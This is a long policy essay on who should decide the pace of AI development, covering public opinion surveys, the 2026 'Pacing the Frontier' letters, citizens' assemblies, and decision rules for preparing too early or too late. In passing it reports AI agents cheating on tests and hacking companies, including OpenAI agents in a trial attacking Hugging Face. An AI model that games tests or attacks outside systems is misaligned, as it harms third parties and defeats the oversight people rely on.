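Citizens can judge which risks from AI are acceptable without predicting when they will arise. A patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to decide whether she would accept a 1% chance of a stroke in exchange for less pain. A worker can likewise decide that she wants a year's notice before software replaces her, whether that happens in 2028 or 2035.

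A seven-country experiment shows that people have fairly clear preferences about how to regulate AI, even when they aren't asked to forecast its progress. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either the government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

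Overall, respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones (roughly 56% versus 44%). The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The table shows which option people preferred in each country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
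| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| UK | Safety | Government | International |
| US | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Political ideology made no difference to these choices. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American government's approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, is the worst match for public preferences, including those of Americans. They also found that respondents with high levels of education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first. Legislators and executives mostly come from this group, so they may choose differently from the public even when both have the same facts.

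However, the experiment doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary. People who considered AI riskier or less predictable preferred safety more strongly, so someone who is wrong about the risk may choose a policy she would otherwise reject. Respondents also didn't learn how much growth or medical progress they might give up for a safer approach, and some would probably have chosen differently if they had known.

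People therefore need less knowledge to have a meaningful say than to make a good forecast, but they still need some. The patient can weigh a 1% chance of a stroke only if someone tells her it is 1%. She also needs to know how soon she has to decide. Voters need to know this too, because laws take years to pass and enforce.

### Why not leave it to legislators?

Voters don't need to understand metal fatigue to have safe aircraft, because they elect legislators who create agencies that hire engineers. The same arrangement could work for AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Federal officials have also acted on technical findings. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend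 two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

Electing representatives resolves much of the concern about what ordinary voters know, but only if those representatives can find out what the companies know. Aviation regulators can demand test data and ground a plane, and everyone can see when one crashes, but an AI company may be the only one that knows about a dangerous test result. The state legislators were responding to incidents that had already become public. Voters also need to know what officials decided and roughly why, so that they can remove those who decide badly.

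### Do insiders have an accurate picture?

AI insiders do not share a single picture of AI's future. In Karger and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the United States. Nothing suggests that the men had seen better evidence, and some of the difference probably comes from what the experts value or whom they expect AI to benefit.

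Many insiders also profit if others have high expectations of AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has raised $20 billion. Yam pointed out that Pew's experts work in or study the field, and people who thought AI harmful might have left it.

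Insiders' financial interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't make those claims wrong. They also don't always push insiders in the same direction. A call to slow down could reduce a company's revenue, but it could also persuade investors that its technology is powerful. Insiders have information that nobody else can see, such as how unreleased models behave. The public has reason to ask for that information, but having it doesn't give insiders the right to decide how much risk others should bear.

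### Who decided in 2026?

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI progress could soon outrun people's ability to control it. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted online, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, so outsiders couldn't check who they were.

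The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains that this was a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the employees turned to the government because each company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that did so alone would lose customers to the others.

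If governments build these tools, someone will have to decide when to use them. An earlier statement gave the public a role in such a decision. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces the statement, which more than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter reported it. The statement treats public consent as a separate condition from safety but doesn't specify how to measure it.

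In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the employees' letter and called for companies to slow down. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that more capable agents could do much more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps he proposed. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

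Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His expertise is relevant to that estimate, but it doesn't settle how much delay is worth accepting. In the same essay, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up cures, as he believes, some patients will die because of a delay that makes everyone else safer. AI researchers have no more authority than other citizens to decide how to weigh those deaths against the added safety.

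In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investors makes serious harm more likely, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei answers that laws take time, so companies should also act voluntarily. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

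Both have a point. Voluntary limits may be better than none while Congress debates, and a company doesn't need public permission to take more care with its own models. But if competitors agreed to limit progress, they would be deciding for everyone how long to wait for AI's benefits. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, which would at least involve elected officials.

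President Trump initially rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump had a better claim than Amodei to decide for Americans, since they had elected him, but his decision may not have been what most of them wanted. In the AP-NORC poll that same month, most Americans said AI was developing too fast.

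On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The public could read about its main terms, but Congress didn't vote on them. Voters could judge the president's party in the midterms five weeks later, though few ranked AI as their top issue.

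In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's highest standards "woefully inadequate". Proposing a law answers part of Karpf's objection, because legislators can amend or reject a proposed law but not a promise that companies made to one another.

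### Publishing what companies know

Disclosure is the most direct way to narrow the gap in knowledge. It can influence officials, as the joint statement by state legislators shows by citing published reports of AI agents' misbehaviour. Outside evaluators could provide such reports more regularly, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them employee-like access. The Decoder reports that Amodei sees openness about real risks as democratic accountability working as it should. Yet Anthropic redacted the central data when METR's researchers studied its work. Evaluators will do more for the public if they can publish findings that a company would rather keep secret.

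Published facts can also be distorted by the time they reach the public. Outlook India described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as part of a joint project between Hugging Face and OpenAI, and The Indian Express called the incident an OpenAI-Hugging Face "experiment". A reader of either article could have thought that Hugging Face had agreed to take part. So disclosure probably helps legislators, journalists and researchers first, and helps voters only if those groups explain the facts correctly.

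### Asking the public for forecasts

Karger and colleagues' survey suggests that members of the public can produce sensible forecasts if they have time and background material. The public's probabilities contradicted one another more often than the other groups' did, but their typical forecasts were close to the economists'. The survey was also cheap, since paying the 401 participants $30 to $40 each came to about $12,000 to $16,000, not counting prizes for the best explanations.

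The study can't show whether the material made participants' forecasts more accurate, because nobody recorded their forecasts before they read it. A government could find out by giving the material to a random half of a panel. But people's forecasts don't reveal what they want, as the disagreement over a job guarantee shows.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries. Unlike a forecasting panel, an assembly can consider what should happen.

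The best evidence that ordinary people can make difficult choices about AI comes from two British juries of 18 people each, which Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021. Over five days, the jurors considered how to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for medical uses, although professionals had often assumed that patients would insist on explanations. For other uses, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The jurors understood the trade-off well enough to judge each use separately, but they didn't have to predict when better AI would arrive.

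Researchers have less evidence on how deliberation changes people's minds about AI. In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held online discussions on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. This may mean that learning about AI reduces fear, but Meta, which makes chatbots, helped organise the discussions, so an independent organiser should repeat them.

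Deliberation can also change views on economic policy. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing national issues at an event called America in One Room. Support fell sharply among Republicans for cutting refugee numbers, and among Democrats for some expensive proposals, such as giving every newborn a government savings bond. Public support for a job guarantee might likewise fall if people discussed its cost, or economists might find that the public has good reasons for wanting one.

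None of these groups considered how fast companies should develop AI, and no government or company had to follow their advice. Lazar and Pascal warn that public "inputs" aren't the same as democratic control. Whoever asks for input chooses the questions and can ignore the answers, and a company with billions of dollars at stake is likely to put its investors first. They therefore suggest a publicly funded alternative to private AI companies, but that would require far more money than governments had committed to public AI research at the time.

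Making deliberation a permanent part of government may be easier. According to the Ash Center's page on *AGI and Democracy*, California has passed a law intended to secure the future of Engaged California, the country's first state-run deliberation programme. Ireland gave an assembly more influence by linking it to a public vote. After the assembly recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, the government held a referendum in 2018, and about two-thirds of voters voted to remove the ban.

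A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI could consider how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. Outside evaluators would have to supply the risk estimates and explain how much they disagree. If Congress promised in advance to vote on the recommendations, its members would have to defend their votes to the public, including people unfamiliar with technical measures of AI progress.

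## Whether preparing too late costs more than preparing too early

No country can time its preparation for AI exactly, so its laws, agencies and insurance will be ready either too early or too late. A citizens' assembly that considered how much delay to accept would also have to decide which of these it would prefer. Many people who write about AI argue that being late is much worse, so governments should plan for the earliest dates that forecasters consider plausible. This argument is strong for some measures and weak for others, and simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

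### The asymmetry argument

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, presents the argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, along with the best criticism of it. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, AI may fail where failures are most harmful, and regulation may become chaotic. If governments prepare in the 2020s and AI arrives only in 2050, they will have paid early for technical staff, ways of testing AI systems and a means of tracking their progress, all of which would have been useful anyway.

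Critics of the asymmetry argument say that too much caution also does harm. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Strict rules can burden start-ups more than large companies, stop developers from publishing their models, and make it harder to use AI for defence. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries this prevents. People tend to underestimate these harms because they are spread thinly and appear late. Taken to extremes, the asymmetry argument can "justify almost any level of precautionary spending", since someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

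The argument looks convincing partly because it compares the worst results of preparing late with the cheapest ways of preparing early. A testing laboratory costs little if AI progress turns out to be slow, but a ban on new models would cost a great deal. RAND's researchers recommend looking for measures that work reasonably well whether progress is fast or slow. That is sensible, but a legislature considering a measure that is valuable only if progress is fast still has to compare the harm of preparing too early with the harm of preparing too late.

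### A date by which to be ready

Let L be the cost of each year that a country is late and E the cost of each year that it is early. Let F(T) be the probability that the change arrives by date T. If the country plans to be ready at T and then postpones by a year, it pays L more if the change has already arrived and saves E if it hasn't. Postponing is worthwhile as long as

(1 − F(T)) × E > F(T) × L

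The best date is the one at which the two sides are equal, which gives

F(T) = E / (E + L)

The table applies this rule to an invented forecast that gives the change a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 25% by 2033 and 50% by 2042.

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Be ready when the probability reaches | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 2029 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 2033 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 2042 |

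In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a modern use, in which electricity grid operators choose their reserves according to how costly a shortage is compared with a surplus.

A single forecast is therefore best only for people with a particular balance between the harm from overestimating and the harm from underestimating. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, illustrates this with a simulated asset price. One forecaster knew exactly how the price was generated and predicted its average, while a pessimist gave the same very low figure every day. The pessimist's errors were slightly smaller on average (0.96 compared with 0.97). When errors were measured relative to the forecast, an optimist who always gave a high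 figure beat them both. Gneiting concludes that asking for a forecast is meaningless unless the forecaster knows how errors will be penalised or which figure to report, such as the mean or the median.

Most discussion of AI timelines concerns medians, but the median is the right date to prepare for only if being ready a year late is as bad as being ready a year early. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Two legislators who accept that forecast could reasonably disagree by 20 years about when to be ready. For the full automation of all occupations, the 10% and 50% dates were 2037 and 2116, so they could disagree by 79 years.

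When being late costs much more than being early, underestimating the chance of early change does more harm than getting the median wrong. If two countries both face a ratio of 9 to 1, each aims to be ready by the date when its voters put the probability of the change at 10%. Suppose the invented forecast is correct. Voters in the first country have the right median, 2042, but they dismiss the early dates and don't reach 10% until 2036. Voters in the second put the median at 2055, 13 years too late, but they reach 10% in 2029, as the forecast does. The first country is therefore ready seven years after the second. If the probability rises evenly between the dates in the forecast, those seven years add an expected cost of 8.75 × E, as much as keeping the preparations going for almost nine years before anyone needs them. With a ratio of 1 to 1, the first country would be ready on the right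 date and the second 13 years late.

The public's median dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey therefore don't show how prepared people would want to be. Someone whose median date for eight-hour software tasks is 2037 might give 2029 a 2% chance or a 20% chance. To find out whether voters underestimate AI in the way that matters most for preparation, pollsters should ask them how likely they think an early date is.

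The formula gives the date by which a measure must be working, so legislators have to subtract the measure's lead time to find when to start. If a law takes seven years, work on one needed by 2029 should have started in 2022. A legislature that has missed the best start date should still start now, beginning with the measures it can finish soonest.

### Costs that don't rise steadily

The rule assumes that every year of lateness does the same harm, but often it doesn't. Hackers could attack an unprotected hospital the day after they get a capable AI agent, so being two years late might do little more harm than being one week late. In other cases, the harm grows faster as the delay gets longer. If companies stop training junior staff, a one-year gap is easy to fill, but after ten years there may be nobody left who can teach. In cases like this, the best date to prepare is earlier than the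 rule suggests.

The loss from acting too early also depends on the policy. Setting up an agency costs roughly the same in 2028 as in 2032, so a country that does it four years early wastes only four years of salaries and interest. A ban deprives people of whatever they would have gained from the banned technology, and that loss grows as the technology improves. E is therefore small for an agency and large for a ban, even if both respond to the same danger.

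The ratios in the table are invented, and RAND's researchers don't estimate real ones, so the formula can't establish that Congress should be ready by 2029. It can still help identify which assumption two people disagree about. If both accept the forecast, but one wants to be ready by 2029 and the other by 2042, they must disagree about the costs.

### Paying a little to decide later

A legislature doesn't have to fix a date now and keep to it. It can also wait for more information, and economists have worked out what that is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or preserve. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. If the owner will find out next year whether the land is worth more developed (D) or preserved (P), then leaving it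 alone this year has an extra value of

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here E[ ] means the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is the average result of choosing after finding out, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference, usually called option value, is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the extra information.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later studied a firm deciding whether to build a factory before it knows the price of its product. The firm can build now, or wait a period, see the price, and build only if building would be profitable. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the value of waiting follows the same formula in both problems.

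The same method applies to preparation for AI. Suppose full preparation costs 40, being unprepared costs 200, and there is a 20% chance that the preparation is needed. Doing nothing then costs 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average, the same as preparing fully now. But a government could spend 5 on readiness, for example by drafting a law, hiring a small staff and testing a payment system, and spend another 40 only if full preparation proves necessary. That would cost 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 on average, about a third as much.

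This works only if a signal comes early enough to complete the preparation. Let s be the chance that it does so when the preparation is needed, and f the chance of a false alarm when it isn't. The average cost becomes

5 + 0.2 × (40s + 200(1 − s)) + 0.8 × 40f = 45 − 32(s − f)

| Signal comes in time, if needed | False alarm, if not needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13 |
| 50% | 0% | 29 |
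| 50% | 25% | 37 |
| 50% | 50% | 45 |

Readiness beats the other two choices if s is at least 16 percentage points higher than f. Even a poor signal can meet that standard and be worth paying for. But if the rest of the preparation takes three years and the signal comes one year before the harm, s is zero and the government has wasted the 5 it spent on readiness.

The government also has to be able to act when the signal comes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies companies that can adopt AI fully, run a small pilot, or wait. It cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a decision made in stages isn't automatically an option. To have an option, the decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a real choice at that point. A draft law to protect payroll clerks meets none of these conditions if 41 senators will block it whatever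 the evidence shows. A company that runs a pilot also learns things about its own operations that it wouldn't learn by waiting. Similarly, a state that tried wage insurance in one county would learn how to check claims and how many people apply.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher points out that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) notes that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. That assumption doesn't always hold for AI. If no employer uses AI to screen job applicants, nobody will find out how often it rejects good ones.

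Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this problem over two years. AI brings a benefit b each year and may do damage d, which is larger than b. A planner chooses how widely to adopt it in the first year, and wider use makes any damage more likely to show. For b = 1, d = 4 and a second year that counts 90% as much as the first, the table gives the highest chance of harm at which the planner should adopt AI fully straight away.

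| What the planner can learn and undo | Adopt fully if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| Use teaches nothing | 25% |
| Use reveals harm, and adoption is reversible | 39% |
| Use reveals harm, but adoption is irreversible | 15% |

When the planner can reverse course, it is worth risking one bad year to find out whether AI is harmful. When she can't, she should start more slowly or not at all. (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the formula for the reversible case where its own derivation gives a plus. The printed version would raise the 39% to 61%.)

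Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, because they assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, even without wider use. In their model, a new technology is best adopted gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. On those assumptions, voters who discovered that they had underestimated the pace of AI progress should want companies to adopt AI more slowly.

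Both assumptions hold for some risks. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make weapons, so time and money are enough to learn about that danger, but they can't learn there what happens to wages when a million clerks start using AI agents. A government learns most about such effects from limited use that it can stop.

Regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a few companies try a new product under supervision before deciding on general rules, are one way to arrange this. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) explains why this can work even when companies know more than the regulator and have little reason to be honest. A company that profits from a technology will usually want to continue for longer than the regulator would, so if the company becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator can be confident that stopping is right. But a trial is reversible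 only if its effects stay inside it, and a test can affect outsiders, as it did in July when OpenAI agents taking part in one attacked Hugging Face.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Irreversibility, often presented as a reason to act early, can also be a reason to wait, because it applies to policies as well as to the harm they are meant to prevent. Pindyck (1998) describes both effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years whatever governments do later, so there is also a reason to act now. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes the same point about spending on equipment that has only one use, such as fishing boats.

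Pindyck calculates how much the first effect matters in a simple case, a policy that permanently ends some kind of pollution at a cost nobody can recover. An ordinary cost-benefit test would adopt it as soon as the harm avoided is worth as much as the policy costs. When future harm is uncertain, the harm avoided has to be larger than the cost by a factor of

γ / (γ − 1), where ½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ = r

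Here r is the interest rate, α the expected yearly growth of the harm from a given amount of pollution, and σ its yearly volatility. With an interest rate of 4%, no expected growth and a volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the policy is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40%, it should wait until the policy is worth about 3.7 times its cost.

If a permanent licensing system for AI developers proved unnecessary, companies couldn't recover what they had spent on compliance, and the licensed ones would lobby to keep the system. People disagree widely about how harmful AI will be, so on this reasoning the case for licensing should be very strong before a legislature makes it permanent.

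Some of the harm from preparing too late could also be permanent. A developer can't recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A country that loses its democracy may take decades to restore it, if it ever does. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The forecast doesn't show that earlier preparation would prevent this.

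Researchers have tried to weigh the benefit of waiting to learn more about climate change against the risk of irreversible damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early can be best if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. With realistic figures, the risk of irreversible damage usually matters more, which supports an early carbon tax.

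AI looks more like the second case, because its capabilities double within months while evidence about its effects takes years to gather. But climate researchers can base their figures on long records of temperatures and emissions, and no similar records exist for AI. A carbon tax is also easier to reverse than most early measures proposed for AI, since a government can simply lower the rate. The comparison therefore supports early measures that are easy to change more than it supports early action in general.

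Another reason to wait is that better AI might make preparation easier, for example by helping officials test other AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers which problems people could leave to a later, trustworthy superintelligence. It makes exceptions for problems that arise before then, opportunities that close early, and measures that take a long time to work. Public insurance against job losses belongs among these exceptions, because Maria, the payroll clerk, could lose her job to a system far less capable than a superintelligence.

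### Who pays for each mistake

The formula treats a country as one person who bears both costs, but different people usually bear them. For example, a country might plan public insurance for workers displaced by AI. Each year the insurance is late costs a million workers $9,000 each, or $9 billion. Each year it is early costs 150 million taxpayers $20 each, or $3 billion. The ratio for the whole country is 3 to 1, so the insurance should be ready when the probability reaches 25%, which is 2033 in the invented forecast.

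If Maria is one of the million, she loses 450 times as much if the scheme is late as she does if it is early, so she should want it even when the probability is only 0.2%. A taxpayer whose job is safe loses nothing if the scheme is late, so no date is too late for him. People in these positions can believe the same forecast and still want different dates, so correcting their beliefs about AI would not make them agree. The date a legislature chooses will depend on which group it gives more weight.

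In reality, neither Maria nor the taxpayer knows whether they will be one of the million. Both might therefore want the insurance, which makes agreement easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this "veil of ignorance" among the reasons for settling some questions early. Once people can see whose jobs AI is taking, those with safe jobs will have less reason to pay. Waiting for better evidence can therefore reduce support for a measure even when the evidence shows that people need it.

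Companies burdened by strict rules know it and can lobby against them, but patients may never find out that the rules delayed a medicine that would have helped them. RAND's criticism that the harms of regulation get too little weight therefore applies more to these patients, and to companies that are never founded, than to large AI companies, which can make sure politicians hear about their costs.

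### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If being a year late is a million times as bad as being a year early, then under the formula the country should be ready once the probability reaches one in a million. Almost any imaginable disaster is at least that likely, so the country would have to prepare for all of them at once. This is the most serious weakness of the asymmetry argument, because people can always lower the required probability by describing a worse disaster.

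The answer depends partly on how much a particular measure would reduce the danger. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $100 million. A measure that would prevent a tenth of that expected loss is worth at most $10 million, however frightening the disaster is. Money spent on it also can't be spent on protection against more likely dangers, such as vaccines and flood defences.

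Critics can also describe enormous losses from acting early. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cure for cancer, or give an authoritarian government time to overtake democratic ones. If we count tiny chances of vast losses, we have to count them on both sides, and the comparison then depends on guesses that nobody can check.

Some small probabilities still deserve attention. Engineers design nuclear power stations for accidents with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a year, because they can trace how such an accident would develop and test the parts that would prevent it. A warning about AI deserves more weight if it describes each step towards the harm, if some of those steps have already happened, and if the proposed measure would interrupt one of them. Warnings about AI-enabled hacking meet this standard better than warnings about most more distant dangers.

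### What is still useful if AI is slow

RAND's report distinguishes measures that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The second group includes imposing strict safety requirements immediately, which makes sense if AI advances quickly, and leaving workers to adjust by themselves, which makes sense if it advances slowly. The table applies this distinction to seven common proposals.

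| Measure | If AI is slow | If AI is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI capability | Costs little and shows that alarming forecasts were wrong | Gives the signal for other measures |
| Incident reporting | Reveals ordinary faults, such as unfair hiring software | Gives early warning of serious failures |
| Technical experts in government | Help to buy and supervise ordinary software | Can test new models and advise in a crisis |
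| Automatic unemployment insurance | Pays out in ordinary recessions | Pays displaced workers without a new law |
| Moratorium on new models | Gives up benefits and prevents little harm | Gains time, if other countries stop too |
| Licensing of developers | Protects large companies from competition | May keep dangerous models away from careless developers |
| Large retraining scheme | Trains people for changes that don't come | May train people for jobs that AI takes next |

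The first four measures have a small E, so the exact forecast hardly matters. Even a voter who thinks AI will improve slowly has reason to support them. The last three need a better forecast, or a way to limit the damage if the forecast is wrong.

The United States already has a form of automatic insurance in its Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970. The programme gives unemployed workers in a state up to 13 more weeks of payments when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. Congress doesn't have to vote each time, and the programme costs little when unemployment is low.

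However, it would respond badly to some effects of AI. If unemployment rose slowly for several years, it might never exceed the recent average by 20%. Graduates who can't find a first job because companies have stopped hiring aren't counted, since most have never qualified for benefits. Congress could change the test now with little effort, while writing a new one during a crisis would take longer.

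Retraining seems less useful than its popularity suggests. If AI progresses slowly, many people will learn skills for jobs that don't appear. If AI automates many kinds of office work at once, RAND's researchers warn, there may not be enough comparable new jobs to retrain for. A large scheme is therefore most useful if progress falls between these cases, and AI eliminates some occupations but leaves similar ones alone. But the same researchers say that building the capacity to retrain people takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government can prepare courses and agreements with colleges now, and wait to enrol large numbers until it knows which occupations are shrinking.

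### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event occurs. It is meant to solve the evidence dilemma by setting the response in advance and leaving the date open. People who disagree about when AI will reach a certain level can still agree on what to do if it does, and those who expect it never to happen lose little by agreeing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the best-known example in AI. In it, Anthropic promised to add stronger safeguards and better protection against theft if a model could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The policy led Anthropic to take these steps for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

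But Anthropic could change the promise, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a commitment is weakest when keeping it would hurt the company most. A law would be harder to abandon and would also bind competitors.

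RAND's researchers suggest events that should at least make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI doing more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since the time horizon would reach two working weeks by early spring at the pace METR reported in November. But people could dispute whether it had happened, because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. A usable commitment to respond to such an event has to name the test, the success rate and the organisation that decides whether the event has occurred.

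The researchers doubt that such "trip wires" should trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and policy has hardly changed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar dispute about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some forecasters took the decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level and expected governments to restrict models soon. They pointed to the European Commission's power under the EU AI Act, available since August 2026, to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Others thought governments would see less need to act if companies were already holding back.

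An automatic response is still reasonable when its trigger is easy to measure and a false alarm would do little harm. Longer unemployment benefits meet both conditions. A shutdown of AI development meets neither, so reaching the threshold for one should lead to a prompt vote by legislators, not an automatic shutdown. The type of evidence required should also suit the response. A government can wait for job losses before it pays benefits, but it needs to act before someone uses a model to make a weapon.

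### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. It lets a measure start before the evidence that an if-then commitment would wait for, but someone must later show that the measure should continue. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that may be premature but can't safely wait. They also reduce the harm from acting too early, because a mistaken rule expires without needing a majority to repeal it.

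The USA PATRIOT Act shows how this works. Congress passed it in October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of those two allowed the government to demand business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That power lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it the next day with a ban on bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

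A sunset clause guarantees a deadline, but it doesn't ensure that legislators review the law carefully. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers permanent at the first opportunity. It reformed the law in 2015 only after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed in 2013 how the National Security Agency was using its power. Without that information, legislators might have renewed that power unchanged. An AI law with an expiry date should therefore also require the government to publish what the law has cost and what it has prevented.

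Expiry dates can also weaken a rule while it is in force. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that companies are especially sensitive to risk when they can delay spending that they can't recover. A company that expects a safety rule to expire in two years may do the minimum and lobby against renewal. A longer period reduces this problem but keeps a bad rule in place longer. Five years might suit a reporting duty that companies can meet cheaply, but would be too short for a rule that makes them rebuild their data centres.

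The period before a rule expires has to include enough time for the rule to operate. If Colorado's first AI Act, which never took effect, had been set to expire in 2026, legislators would have had an occasion to review it but no evidence about whether it worked.
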